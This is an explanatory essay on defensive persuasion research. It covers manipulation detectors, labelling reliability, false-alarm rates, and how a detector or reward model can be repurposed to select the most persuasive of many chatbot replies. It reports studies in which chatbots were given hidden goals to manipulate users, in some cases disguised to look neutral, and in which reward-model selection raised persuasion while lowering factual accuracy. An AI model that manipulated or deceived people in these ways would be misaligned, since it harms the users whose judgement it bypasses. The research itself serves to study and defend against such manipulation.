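# Defensive persuasion research and the dual-use problem of manipulation detectors

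## What is defensive persuasion research, and why is it dual-use?

Defensive persuasion research studies how AI systems change what people believe and do, in order to protect people from manipulation. Researchers build software that detects manipulative messages, run experiments to measure how far a chatbot can shift an opinion, and design warnings and counter-arguments. The work is dual-use because anyone who can recognise and measure manipulation also knows something about how to do it, so parts of the research could easily be used for harm.

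*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), a project from the MIT Media Lab, shows how the difficulty arises. It tested whether a warning that appears during a chat helps people resist a chatbot that is steering them. Testing such a warning requires a manipulative chatbot, so the team built one. Participants used it to plan a week in Paris and then to research a work presentation. At ten fixed points, the underlying model, GPT-4o, received an instruction to manipulate the user, for example by flattering their taste or claiming to remember the smell of bread. One instruction was to praise a hotel warmly for two or three sentences and give its rival exactly one plain sentence, although the praised hotel cost more and had worse Google ratings.

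Without a warning, participants went along with 71.7% of the steered suggestions. Some of that was probably ordinary agreeableness, since there was no honest chatbot for comparison. When a cartoon dog beside the chat barked and named the suspected tactic, the rate fell to 53.7%. Two kinds of briefing before the chat made no significant difference, nor did a version of the warning that required a written reply.

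The team learned something useful about warnings, but it also built a chatbot scripted to steer people. The paper includes the core of each instruction, and the team offers the whole set-up to other researchers as a reusable testbed. The instructions are little cause for concern, since any competent copywriter could write the same lines. It is much less clear whether larger datasets, and models trained on them, are also of little concern.

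### Persuasion, manipulation and the line between them

Persuasion is any attempt to use communication to change what a person believes or does. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Deception is manipulation that plants a false belief, but a message can manipulate without deceiving. For example, a guilt trip may rest entirely on true statements.

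A Google DeepMind team that included two of the same researchers later sharpened these definitions so that it could measure manipulation. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) say that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence survives the listener's scrutiny, while manipulation deliberately gets around that scrutiny. Manipulation therefore does a "process harm" even when it fails or leaves the person better off. It also does an "outcome harm" if it changes the person's mind or behaviour in a way that goes against their interests. To measure the process, the team counts eight cues in a model's messages: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning outsiders, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity.

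An influence operation is an organised, usually covert campaign to shape what a population believes, discusses or does. In *Can AI persuade us?*, Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan describe one in which accounts linked to a China-based operation used AI tools to write polarising posts for both sides of the political spectrum. Not every post in such a campaign has to be manipulative. Some may be true and even well argued, but the campaign is still an influence operation because it is coordinated and its sponsor is hidden.

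The definitions are hard to apply to actual messages. A coaching chatbot might write to a client: "Your blood sugar has risen two years running, and your children need you healthy. Don't let them down again this week." The first clause gives evidence, while the last sentence appeals to guilt, which a cue detector (a system that flags manipulative tactics in a text, without predicting whether they work) ought to flag. But the client's children are a good reason to exercise, and El-Sayed and colleagues hold that sound reasoning takes relevant emotions into account. They give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise while shaming the client's body, and they concede that the distinction is "hard to sustain in practice".

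Other criteria classify the coaching message differently. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) sort existing definitions along four axes: whether the system has an incentive to change people, whether it acts with something like intent, whether the influence is covert, and whether it does harm. They found no consensus on which of these a definition needs. The coaching message is ordinary persuasion under the covertness criterion, because the client knows exactly what the chatbot is trying to get them to do. It may also help the client, in which case it wouldn't meet the harm criterion either.

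If an experiment records only how far people changed their minds, researchers can't tell whether evidence or guilt persuaded them. For this reason, Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy," even though they set out to study manipulation. Data on what changes people's minds therefore mix the effects of good reasons and manipulative tactics, and a model trained on them may learn both.

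### Three kinds of defensive work and what they produce

Detection is the most obviously protective kind of defensive persuasion research. Researchers list manipulation tactics, collect conversations and label which messages use which tactic. They then train a classifier on the labels, or describe the tactics to a general-purpose language model and ask it to classify the messages, as Poonsiriwong and colleagues did with Llama 3.3, a model anyone can download. The outputs are a list of tactics, a labelled dataset, a prompt and a scoring model. The list is of very little use to a manipulator, since salespeople and swindlers have long known about guilt and false scarcity. The dataset is more useful because someone with a little technical skill could use the labelled examples to train a model to write manipulative messages, although the messages might not work on anyone.

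An outcome predictor, a model trained on human responses to predict how far a message will change someone's belief or behaviour, would be a better guide to how well a message will work. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) recorded people's beliefs before and after 1,035 conversations with a chatbot, most of which had a hidden agenda. Prompts from earlier detection research barely tracked how much those beliefs had moved, and the paper calls such detectors "linguistic classifiers" and not "behavioral predictors". The researchers then gave four general-purpose language models each transcript with the person's starting belief, and asked for the belief afterwards. The predicted changes correlated with the real ones at between 0.38 and 0.46, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. That is a modest result, but the models had no special training for the task,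 and a manipulator choosing between two drafts wants to know which will work better. Only this kind of score estimates that.

Studies that measure persuasion produce the data from which outcome predictors are made. Akbulut and colleagues recruited 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India, and had them either talk with Google's Gemini 3 Pro or read information cards about public policy, investments or health supplements. Some participants talked to a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use specific manipulative cues, while others talked to one that was given only a hidden goal and told not to deceive. Studies like this produce a test protocol, prompts, transcripts matched to participants' beliefs before and after, and findings about what was effective.

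A protocol is slow to reuse because running it takes money and many participants, while a prompt can be copied in seconds. The most directly reusable output is a trained persuader, a model trained to be better at changing people's minds, because its user only has to supply a new topic. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite earlier work in which such training made models more persuasive but sometimes less factually accurate.

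The third kind of work counters false or manipulative messages. It includes warnings like the barking dog, and prebunking, which shows people a weakened form of a trick so that they will resist it later. In a prebunking game called *Bad News*, players take the part of someone producing misinformation, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues asked one group of participants to draft a manipulative message as practice. These exercises do teach a little manipulation, though hardly enough to worry about. A chatbot that argues people out of false beliefs is a more serious case. Hinds and colleagues cite evidence that conversational AI can reduce belief in conspiracy theories, in some cases lastingly. Because the operator of such a chatbot chooses the topic, Hinds and colleagues call AI persuasion itself a dual-use capability, with effects that depend on who deploys it and how.

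A single study often produces most of these things at once. Shen and colleagues published a taxonomy of manipulation, the dataset of conversations with measured changes in belief, the full prompts for every version of their chatbot, and the first benchmark for predicting belief change. They say their goal is protective, and they kept to everyday topics and mild stakes. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) have since adapted the chatbot for another defensive study, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. They made it subtler after pilot users saw through it, and found that on-screen warnings cut its effect on beliefs by 78%.

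### Dual-use, information hazards and marginal uplift

"Dual-use" has two easily confused meanings. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) notes that the term sometimes covers items with both commercial and military applications, as in American export rules, and sometimes anything that can do both good and harm. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), an early survey of the problem, applies both meanings to AI. Its closest parallel to a manipulation detector is software that examines programs for security flaws, which defenders can use to fix the flaws and attackers can use to exploit them.

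For persuasion research, the contrast between good and harmful uses is more helpful than the one between military and civilian uses. A military unit may use a detector to protect its own soldiers, and a civilian firm may use the same detector to make a scam more persuasive. But a loose definition based on good and harmful uses covers nearly everything. Brundage and colleagues remark that AI is dual-use in the way human intelligence is, and they doubt that researchers could simply avoid producing anything with a harmful application. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2023) therefore suggests a stricter test that counts a technology as dual-use only if it has a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm. A published list of manipulative tactics would almost certainly not qualify. Whether a model trained on what changed people's minds would qualify depends on evidence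 about how well such models work outside the laboratory.

The concept of an information hazard makes the worry more precise. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines it as a risk arising from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. In a data hazard, the danger lies in the details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. In an idea hazard, the general idea is enough for a capable reader to cause harm. In an attention hazard, the information is already public, and the harm comes from drawing attention to it. Bostrom's explanation of the attention hazard applies closely to defensive research. An adversary must search through countless ways of doing harm to find the effective ones, and the better defenders become at identifying their own worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to that search. Under this scheme, a dataset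 of successful manipulations is a data hazard, while a headline announcing that chatbots out-argue people is at most an attention hazard.

How much harm follows also depends on who uses the material. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (2019), which deals with faked audio and images, sorts hazards by the adversary they help. Finished products help people with few technical skills or only a weak motive, detailed data help those with some skill, and attention to the technology helps those who had not realised it could serve them. Applied to persuasion, this ranks a trained persuader with a simple chat window as the greatest hazard, closely followed by prompts, then datasets and scoring models, with protocols and general findings near the bottom. Because the ranking is based on ease of use, it may not hold for a well-funded intelligence service, which could build its own chat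 window and might well value the dataset more.

The other idea is marginal uplift, which is what a publication or tool adds to the abilities a malicious actor already has. It adapts the concept of marginal risk from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), a paper about AI models whose weights anyone can download. Marginal risk is the risk a new release adds, given the misuse and defences that already exist.

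The experiments of Akbulut and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the uplift from a manipulative prompt. In conversations about public policy, telling the model to use manipulative cues raised the share of its replies containing one from 8.8% to 30.3%, but the model was no better at changing beliefs or behaviour than when it had only a hidden goal. Since anyone can write a hidden goal, publishing the list of cues would have done very little to help a propagandist change beliefs or behaviour on public policy. On investments and health supplements, however, the explicit instructions did produce larger changes on one measure of belief each. Uplift therefore has to be estimated separately for each research output, use and topic.

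*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) frames the decision researchers then face as whether disclosure will, on balance, promote the harm or help prevent it. Researchers can respond in three broad ways. They can publish openly, as Shen and colleagues did with their data and prompts, so that every defender can use the work. They can share only with vetted users. For example, *Cultivating Forensic Reasoning for Generalizable Multimodal Manipulation Detection* (2026), on spotting doctored images and text, keeps its generation prompts unpublished and opens its dataset only to researchers who sign a usage agreement. Or they can choose not to build a system at all, if they think that a trained persuader, for example, could leak or be copied however carefully its makers guard it.

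## How does a manipulation detector work, and how reliable is it?

Most manipulation detectors are cue detectors, which only have to recognise a manipulative tactic, not predict whether it will work. Even this is difficult, partly because people disagree about which messages contain such a tactic. Outcome predictors instead classify messages by whether they change someone's mind. The one in *A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven Approach to Persuasion Detection* (Hoang, Ransom and colleagues, 2025) did this for Reddit comments with up to 83% accuracy.

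### From a list of tactics to a warning

A cue detector starts with a list of tactics, and researchers have no standard one. Akbulut and colleagues list eight cues, while Shen and colleagues list 17 tactics, including flattery, scarcity and appeals to authority. *CogManip* (2026), which tests how 13 language models behave towards simulated users, has 15 strategies. A longer list allows more informative warnings, but it also gives labellers more similar categories to confuse.

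The next step is to collect examples and label them. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this on a large scale for customer-service chatbots. The researchers wrote 540 everyday decisions with two options each, such as whether an airline passenger should take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. They asked each of 15 models up to 20 times which option it would recommend, and kept the decisions on which it had a clear preference. Then they told the model to get the customer to take the other option, so any rise in recommendations for that option had to come from the instruction. The customer's message also disclosed something personal, such as that money was extremely tight or, in a matched version, that it was no issue.

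This produced 619,600 replies. Two language models labelled each reply, first for whether it pushed the operator's option, and then for whether any sentence used the customer's disclosure as a reason or as pressure to accept. Telling someone short of money to take the voucher because money is tight counts as exploitation, especially as the refund is worth $270 more, but expressing sympathy does not.

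The third step is to build the classifier. The quick way is to prompt a general-purpose language model, as the makers of the barking dog did. Researchers can instead fine-tune a small language model, which means training it further on the labelled examples until its answers match the labels. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned their detectors on replies from nine open models, then tested them on decisions and on six commercial models that were absent from the training data.

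A classifier produces a score, so someone must choose the threshold above which the user sees a warning. A low threshold catches more manipulation but also flags more innocent messages. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen manipulative message scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector 100%. For people who receive the warnings, a more useful measure is how much the detector catches at a fixed false-alarm rate. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of detectors for deception and flattery, reports this measure at a false-alarm rate of 1%. It gives no figure for test sets with fewer than 100 innocent examples, because a single false alarm would put the rate above 1%.

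### How far people agree on the labels

Detectors learn from labels, and researchers also use labels to grade them. If two careful people label the same messages differently, it is unclear what a correct answer would even be. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two people would reach by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

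Suppose two people read the same 100 messages and each flag 10 as manipulative. They both flag four of the same messages and both leave 84 unflagged, so they agree on 88 of the 100. Two people who each flagged 10% at random would agree 82% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The low figure is fair, because they agreed on only four of the 16 messages that at least one of them flagged.

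Real labels are sometimes this poor. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana, 2025) compared GPT-4's labels with a person's on whether someone asking for a charity donation was appealing to logic, emotion or credibility, and kappa was also 0.33. Agreement is higher on narrower questions. Two people who checked 300 of the replies collected by Jiang and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.90 on whether a reply pushed the operator's option, and 0.69 on whether it exploited what the customer had disclosed. The second question is closer to what most people mean by manipulation.

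The two labelling models also agreed less about exploitation, and the researchers trained and tested their detectors only on replies that both models labelled the same way. This is a sensible way to get clean data, but it removes many borderline cases, so the detectors would probably do worse on the full range of replies a real chatbot writes.

### What the best detectors score

*Resistance Against Manipulative AI* (Wilczyński, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and Biecek, 2024) proposed an early detector called a "manipulation fuse", a prompted language model that would block misleading answers or attach a warning. In a test on 140 quiz hints, the two best versions caught 93% and 100% of the manipulative ones, but only when they could also see the instruction that had produced the hint. About a third of the hints they flagged were not manipulative. *DarkPatterns-LLM* (2025) tested GPT-4, Claude 3.5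 and Llama 3, all now old, and reported scores from 65.2% to 89.7%. The models were consistently weak on messages that undermine a person's autonomy.

Jiang and colleagues built a newer and much larger benchmark. In its hardest task, every reply pushes the operator's option, and the detector must classify the push as either exploiting the customer's disclosure or ordinary salesmanship. The two kinds are equally common, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The best fine-tuned detector was right 79% of the time when given only the reply and 83% when also given the customer's message, with an AUROC of about 91%. General-purpose models that were only prompted with a question about the reply reached at most 62% accuracy.

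Prompting could still work despite that gap. The models that answered the question were small or lightweight, and the labels themselves came from prompted models. Those labeling models examined each reply sentence by sentence and were given the operator's goal, which an outside auditor would not have.

Another of their tests shows why a detector needs to read the customer's message. The researchers kept each reply but replaced the customer's disclosure with its opposite, and the labelling models judged the pair again. The label flipped for 4,226 replies, meaning that the models judged the same words exploitative toward one customer and harmless to the other. A detector that read only the reply, such as a list of suspicious phrases, could do no better than chance on these, while one that also read the customer's message was right 96% of the time.

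The detectors were weakest when customers were vulnerable, which is when people most need them. On replies from the open models, they missed 15% to 29% of exploitative pushes aimed at vulnerable customers, compared with 8% to 16% in the matched versions. This may be because a sentence that comforts someone in distress shares most of its words with one that exploits the distress. When a kind of vulnerability was absent from the training data, AUROC was 11 points lower than with training on the same number of replies covering all kinds.

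It was harder still to tell whether the operator was responsible. Models sometimes push an option without any instruction, so an auditor holding a company to account has to distinguish these cases from those where the operator told the model to do it. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its goal and write like a neutral adviser, the AUROC of detectors trained on open sales pitches fell to between 53% and 61% on this task. The two human labellers did little better, answering 56% and 66% of a sample of 50 correctly. Including disguised replies in the training data raised the detectors' score on the commercial models from 53% to 84%. Detectors can therefore learn to recognise disguised promotion, but they first need examples of it or something similar.

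All these results come from single replies in English to invented customers. Real manipulation may build up over a long conversation in which no single message looks bad.

### Why most alarms can be false

Benchmarks usually contain about as many manipulative messages as innocent ones. In ordinary use, manipulative messages may be rare, in which case a larger share of a detector's alarms will be false than on the benchmark.

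Suppose that 1 message in 1,000 is manipulative, and that a detector catches 90% of the manipulative messages and wrongly flags 5% of the innocent ones. Out of 100,000 messages, 100 are manipulative and the detector catches 90 of them. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 innocent messages, which is 4,995. Only 90 of the 5,085 flags, or less than 2%, are correct. Most flags are wrong because there are so many innocent messages that even a small error rate among them produces far more false flags than there are manipulative messages.

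The table shows the share of flags that would be right for other assumptions, always with a detector that catches 90% of manipulation.

| Manipulative messages | 5% false alarms | 1% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 8% | 47% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 48% | 90% |
| 1 in 10 | 67% | 91% | 99% |

No one knows which row applies to the chatbots people use, and it surely differs between an honest assistant and one with a sales target. False alarms also add up within a conversation. If a chatbot sends 20 non-manipulative messages and each has an independent 5% chance of being flagged, the user has a 64% chance of seeing at least one false alarm. People may well learn to ignore such warnings.

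A noisy detector is more useful for judging a chatbot than for judging a message. The same detector would flag about 50 of 1,000 replies from an honest chatbot, and about 135 of 1,000 from a chatbot that manipulated its users in one reply out of ten. If the false-alarm rate was well known and similar for both, an auditor could be fairly confident that something was wrong with the second chatbot without knowing which of its flagged replies were manipulative.

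### Warnings that did not need a detector

The DISARM study by Smith and colleagues tested how well warnings could work if detection were not a problem. The researchers recruited 488 people in the United States to ask a chatbot for advice on one of eight topics. The chatbot had a harmful hidden objective, such as nudging someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. Before each reply, it had to write a plan using at most one of the 17 tactics in Shen and colleagues' taxonomy and at most one hidden incentive.

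For 238 of the participants, an interface called DISARM turned those plans into warnings. After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM displayed a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. Each reply that used a tactic had a small tag classifying the tactic as emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Participants who clicked on a reply saw the relevant phrase highlighted, the name of the tactic, an explanation of how it might be affecting them and the incentive behind it. The other 250 participants talked to the same chatbot without DISARM.

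Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. On average, they moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's objective without warnings and 3.3 points with warnings, 78% less. Warned participants also trusted the chatbot's intentions less, at 3.5 compared with 5.0 on a seven-point scale. Their intention to follow its advice fell too, though by less than their opinion of its ethics or reliability. About 40% of their messages showed no resistance, and fewer than 5% challenged the chatbot's motives.

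The researchers relied on the chatbot's plans because a text classifier had failed. Two of them independently labelled 100 replies, with kappas between .352 and .486. A language model used as a classifier then agreed with them barely better than chance, with kappas between .010 and .106. Differences in training and task help explain why the customer-service detector reached 83% accuracy. It had thousands of training examples and answered one yes-or-no question, while this classifier had to identify tactics and incentives without purpose-built training.

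The 78% figure therefore applies to warnings that used inside information to identify the tactic the chatbot had actually chosen and disclose its hidden incentive. A detector reading only the text would have to guess that incentive. Every warned participant was also facing a real manipulator, so the study can't show how false alarms would affect people talking to an honest chatbot. The effect may also be larger than it would be elsewhere because the researchers chose harmful incentives and statements on which the earlier chatbot had moved people most. They tested the notice, tags, explanations and summary together, so no one can tell which of them produced the effect.

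The 12 volunteers in the pilot often recognised the chatbot's manipulation unaided, so they had little interest in the warnings. The researchers then made the chatbot subtler. This tested the interface better, but it matters for the dual-use question because it required them to build a better-disguised manipulator.

### Reading persuasion from a model's activations

Whoever runs a chatbot can look inside it in another way. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, called activations, that represent what it has read so far. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that takes these numbers as its input. For a yes-or-no question it computes

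p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Training changes only w and b and leaves the language model as it was.

Jaipersaud and colleagues trained probes on a small open model, Llama 3.2 3B, using conversations written by GPT-4o. About 100 examples of each class were enough to train them. One probe estimated whether the listener had been persuaded, another estimated which kind of appeal the persuader was using, and five more estimated the listener's personality traits. Because a probe reuses calculations the model has already made, it can check every turn of a conversation with almost no extra computation.

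On artificial dialogues, the persuasion probe classified whole conversations with 95% accuracy, but most of them ended in persuasion, so always answering "persuaded" would also have scored well. Conversations between real people about donating to charity were harder to classify. The probe was most accurate around the middle of these conversations, where people usually said whether they would give, and less accurate when given the whole conversation. In one case, a person refused to donate, but the estimated probability of persuasion rose after the two exchanged polite goodbyes, apparently because the probe treated politeness as agreement.

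These probes look for persuasion, which can be legitimate even when it appeals to emotion, so they are not yet manipulation detectors. The labelling problem also affects the probe for kinds of appeal. Because GPT-4 and a person agreed with a kappa of only 0.33, the researchers instead measured how closely the probe's output resembled that of another language model, which could make the same mistakes. A company can probe its own chatbot, but has little reason to if it wants the chatbot to manipulate customers. An outsider has to feed the transcript to an open model, as this study did, and can see how that model processes the conversation, but not what the original chatbot computed.

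### Evidence from whole campaigns

Investigators of influence operations usually have no access to the model, but they often have thousands of texts. In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,646 French articles from 84 websites that impersonated news outlets. The sites belonged to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian campaign that the French state agency VIGINUM and security researchers at Insikt Group had exposed in 2025. The team compared these articles with 2,385 by human journalists from the same period.

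The most direct evidence was traces of the instructions given to a language model, carelessly left in the published articles. The team found at least one such article on 50 of the 84 sites. Some opened with generated text claiming to be by an expert with 30 years of experience, and others included generated remarks on how the task had been carried out. One site had published a generated ten-point checklist confirming that the article was a French rewrite of its source, left out references to other media, condemned the French and Ukrainian presidents and described Vladimir Putin favourably.

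Measurements across the whole collection fitted that checklist. The fake articles had quotations in about 11% of their sentences, against 32% in the real press articles, and they were vaguer, more subjective and more negative. Nearly 10% of the fake articles shared more than half their sentences with another article, compared with 2.5% of the real ones. The same pattern across 84 sites is hard to explain without a common source, although a single article with few quotations and a gloomy ending would not prove there was one.

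The team also tried to identify the model that wrote the propaganda, but could only narrow the list of candidates. The test relied on the tendency of language models to change AI-written text less than human text when asked to rewrite it. Three models from the Llama 3 family, which Insikt Group had suspected, changed the propaganda less than the journalism. So did Mistral and a model based on it, neither of which anyone had suspected, and Mistral showed the largest difference.

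This kind of forensics is easier than detecting an unknown campaign, since others had already identified the sites. The count of leaks is approximate and comes from one language model, whose findings the team did not check against human labels. A more careful operator could filter out leaked instructions before publishing, so their absence would not show that people wrote the articles.

Coordination may be harder to hide, because a campaign has to repeat its message through many accounts. To measure how well software detects it, researchers need to know which accounts belong to a campaign, and they seldom know this for real operations. *TeleTwin* (2026) addresses this by planting artificial campaigns in real data from the messaging service Telegram. Each fake channel imitates the style of a real one and publishes ten ordinary posts a day as cover, plus campaign posts at four set times. The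 campaigns concern fictional events, so the test creates no disinformation about real people. Fictional events are sufficient because these detectors analyse how channels behave together, not whether their claims are true. This also means that they can't recognise manipulation, since volunteers who openly agree to post the same truthful appeal at the same hour could look coordinated too.

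## How can a detector be turned into a tool for manipulation?

A detector scores messages. Anyone who can generate many versions of a message can score them all and keep the one with the score they want, so software built to find manipulation can also help produce it. How much it helps depends mostly on what the score measures.

### Tactics and effects

Suppose a fraudster wants someone to move their savings and has a language model write 12 versions of the next reply. A cue detector would rank the versions by how much guilt, fear or false urgency they contain. The top-ranked version would be the most heavy-handed, and the target might well recognise it as a scam. An outcome predictor would be more useful to the fraudster because it would rank the versions by how likely the target is to agree.

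Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative cues did not reliably predict how far it changed people's minds, so the two rankings need not match. Most people can spot a guilt trip without software, but nobody can tell by reading a message how far it will change a stranger's mind. An outcome predictor learns this from many people's recorded responses, which are expensive to collect. It is therefore likely to give a manipulator more additional help than a tactic detector would.

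Some researchers offer outcome predictors as detection aids. Hoang and colleagues intend theirs to help spot influence campaigns and counter misinformation. They built it from pairs of comments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their view. The two comments in each pair used similar words, but the person who started the discussion had credited only one with changing their mind. When the researchers asked language models which comment was more persuasive, the models were right 57% to 65% of the time. The researchers then had the models rate each comment on qualities such as interest, truthfulness and emotional tone, and trained a classifier on the ratings, which raised accuracy to between 73% and 83%.

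A classifier that can distinguish a successful comment from an unsuccessful one can also choose between two drafts, without any change to the software. With this classifier, the researchers could also see that the most important qualities were how interesting a comment was and how willing people would be to share it, which gives writers some guidance. But everyone on that forum had asked to be argued with, and different people had written the two comments. The classifier may do much worse at choosing between two drafts by the same model, aimed at someone who never wanted a debate.

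### How much selection gains

Best-of-k selection means generating k candidate replies and sending the one that a scoring model rates highest. A short calculation shows what the gain depends on. Assume that the predicted and true effects of the candidates are jointly normal, meaning roughly that both follow bell curves and rise together along a straight line. Let r be the correlation between them, and let s be the spread (standard deviation) of the true effects in percentage points. A candidate that scores z standard deviations above average then has a true effect that is, on average, r × s × z points above average. Among k independent candidates, the highest score lies on average m standard deviations above the mean, where m is 1.63 for 12 candidates and 1.87 for 20. So

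expected gain ≈ r × s × m

The table applies this formula with a spread of 3 percentage points. It is an illustration, and the inputs are not measurements.

| Candidates (k) | r = 0.05 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 pp | 0.3 pp | 0.7 pp |
| 12 | 0.2 pp | 1.0 pp | 2.0 pp |
| 20 | 0.3 pp | 1.1 pp | 2.2 pp |
| 100 | 0.4 pp | 1.5 pp | 3.0 pp |

Choosing the highest-scoring of 12 candidate replies gains about 2 points if the scores correlate with true effects at r = 0.4, but only about 0.2 points if they correlate at r = 0.05. A cue detector could easily be as weak as that. Going from 12 candidates to 100 takes about eight times as much computing and increases the gain by only half, whereas going from r = 0.05 to r = 0.4 multiplies it by eight. The data behind the scoring model therefore matter more than the number of candidates. Variety matters too, because choosing among 12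 nearly identical replies gains little.

General-purpose models achieved a correlation of about 0.4 when Shen and colleagues asked them to predict belief change. But those predictions compared different people in different conversations, and some people's beliefs are easier to change than others'. Best-of-k selection requires predicting which of several replies would change the same person's beliefs most. This is harder to predict, and harder to check because each person receives only one of the replies. For a single reply, 0.4 is probably optimistic. But a chatbot can select again at every turn, and small gains might add up over a conversation.

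### A reward model tested on people

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tried this on real people in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute and several universities, published in *Science* in December 2025. Their purpose was defensive, and they told participants afterwards that they were worried about people using language models for political persuasion.

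Over three experiments, the team collected 76,977 responses from UK adults, who talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect is the difference in average final agreement between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

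The team used 56,283 conversations from the first experiment to train a reward model, which scores another model's outputs so that its user can select the high-scoring ones. They started from GPT-4o and trained it on conversations cut off after each turn, so that it learned to predict the final effect from an unfinished exchange. They also trained it to predict the person's next message and how the person would rate the conversation, which helped stop it from memorising quirks of the data. In the second experiment, the chatbot wrote 12 candidate replies to each message from a participant, who saw only the one the reward model scored highest. The third experiment used 20 candidates.

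With two open Llama 3.1 models, selection added 2.32 percentage points to an average effect of 7.3, an increase of about a third. The effect of the smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, rose from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger and more expensive model. Hackenburg and colleagues also fine-tuned the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, but this added only 0.26 points, which could have been chance.

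The reward model had a much smaller effect on commercial models. It made no difference in the second experiment and added 0.80 points in the third. The average across both was 0.63 points, on top of an effect of 9.8. The researchers suggest that heavily trained commercial models write more consistent replies, so s in the formula is small and the reward model has less to choose from.

If the reward model had made only one selection per conversation, a gain of 2.32 points from 12 candidates would have required r × s to be about 1.4, for example a correlation of 0.47 with a spread of 3 points. But it selected every reply in conversations that averaged seven turns, so its correlation for any single reply may have been much lower.

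Simpler methods worked about as well. A bare instruction to be persuasive produced an average effect of 8.34 points, while a one-paragraph instruction to argue with facts and evidence produced 10.60. That is nearly the same gain as the Llama models got from the reward model, and it required no training. Two versions of GPT-4o released seven months apart differed by 3.50 points. A manipulator who can use a recent commercial model therefore has little reason to train a reward model. The technique is more useful to someone who needs a small open model because a commercial developer might refuse the work or close their account.

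The methods can also be combined. The reward model compared replies written under the same instruction, so its effect added to the instruction's. The researchers think it could do better if it were also used to choose between instructions. They estimate that a chatbot using the best combination of model, prompt, personal information and training would shift opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average chatbot in the study. Among people who disagreed at the start, the shift would be 26.1 points.

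### What the most persuasive replies contain

The chatbots were most persuasive when they gave people a lot of information. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned them eight instructions, including storytelling, appeals to what other people think, and moral reframing, which ties an issue to the listener's own values. The instruction to use facts and evidence worked best. Moral reframing and deep canvassing, in which the persuader first draws out the person's views, both did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Across the eight instructions, the number of checkable claims correlated with persuasion at 0.77, and each additional claim was associated with a further 0.30 points of persuasion.

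However, the number of claims explains only part of the reward model's success. Selection added only 1.15 claims per conversation on the Llama models. At 0.30 points each, those would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points gained. The reward model had apparently also learned something that a list of known tactics would not have supplied, perhaps which facts to raise with whom.

Accuracy fell as persuasion rose. Selection reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points on the Llama models. The instruction to use facts and evidence had a much larger effect on the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, reducing the share from 78% to 62%. The false claims were probably a side effect, because telling the larger Llama model to make up information led it to make more false claims but did not make it more persuasive. The UK AI Security Institute's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that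 a model trying to give as many facts as it can may become less accurate because it eventually runs out of reliable ones.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found the same link between information and persuasion with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, they compared AI systems with human persuaders, including champion debaters. The number of checkable claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. When the researchers limited the AI to human message lengths and typing speeds, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37 and lost its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching. Participants were poor at noticing errors, and whether they felt that a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the persuader's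 claims were false.

These newer models were told to be informative, but no reward model selected their replies. No one seems to have published a comparable test of a reward model with human participants and 2026 models. If the pattern from 2025 holds, selection would add little to the strongest of them. The effect of one conversation also faded, from a shift of 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later.

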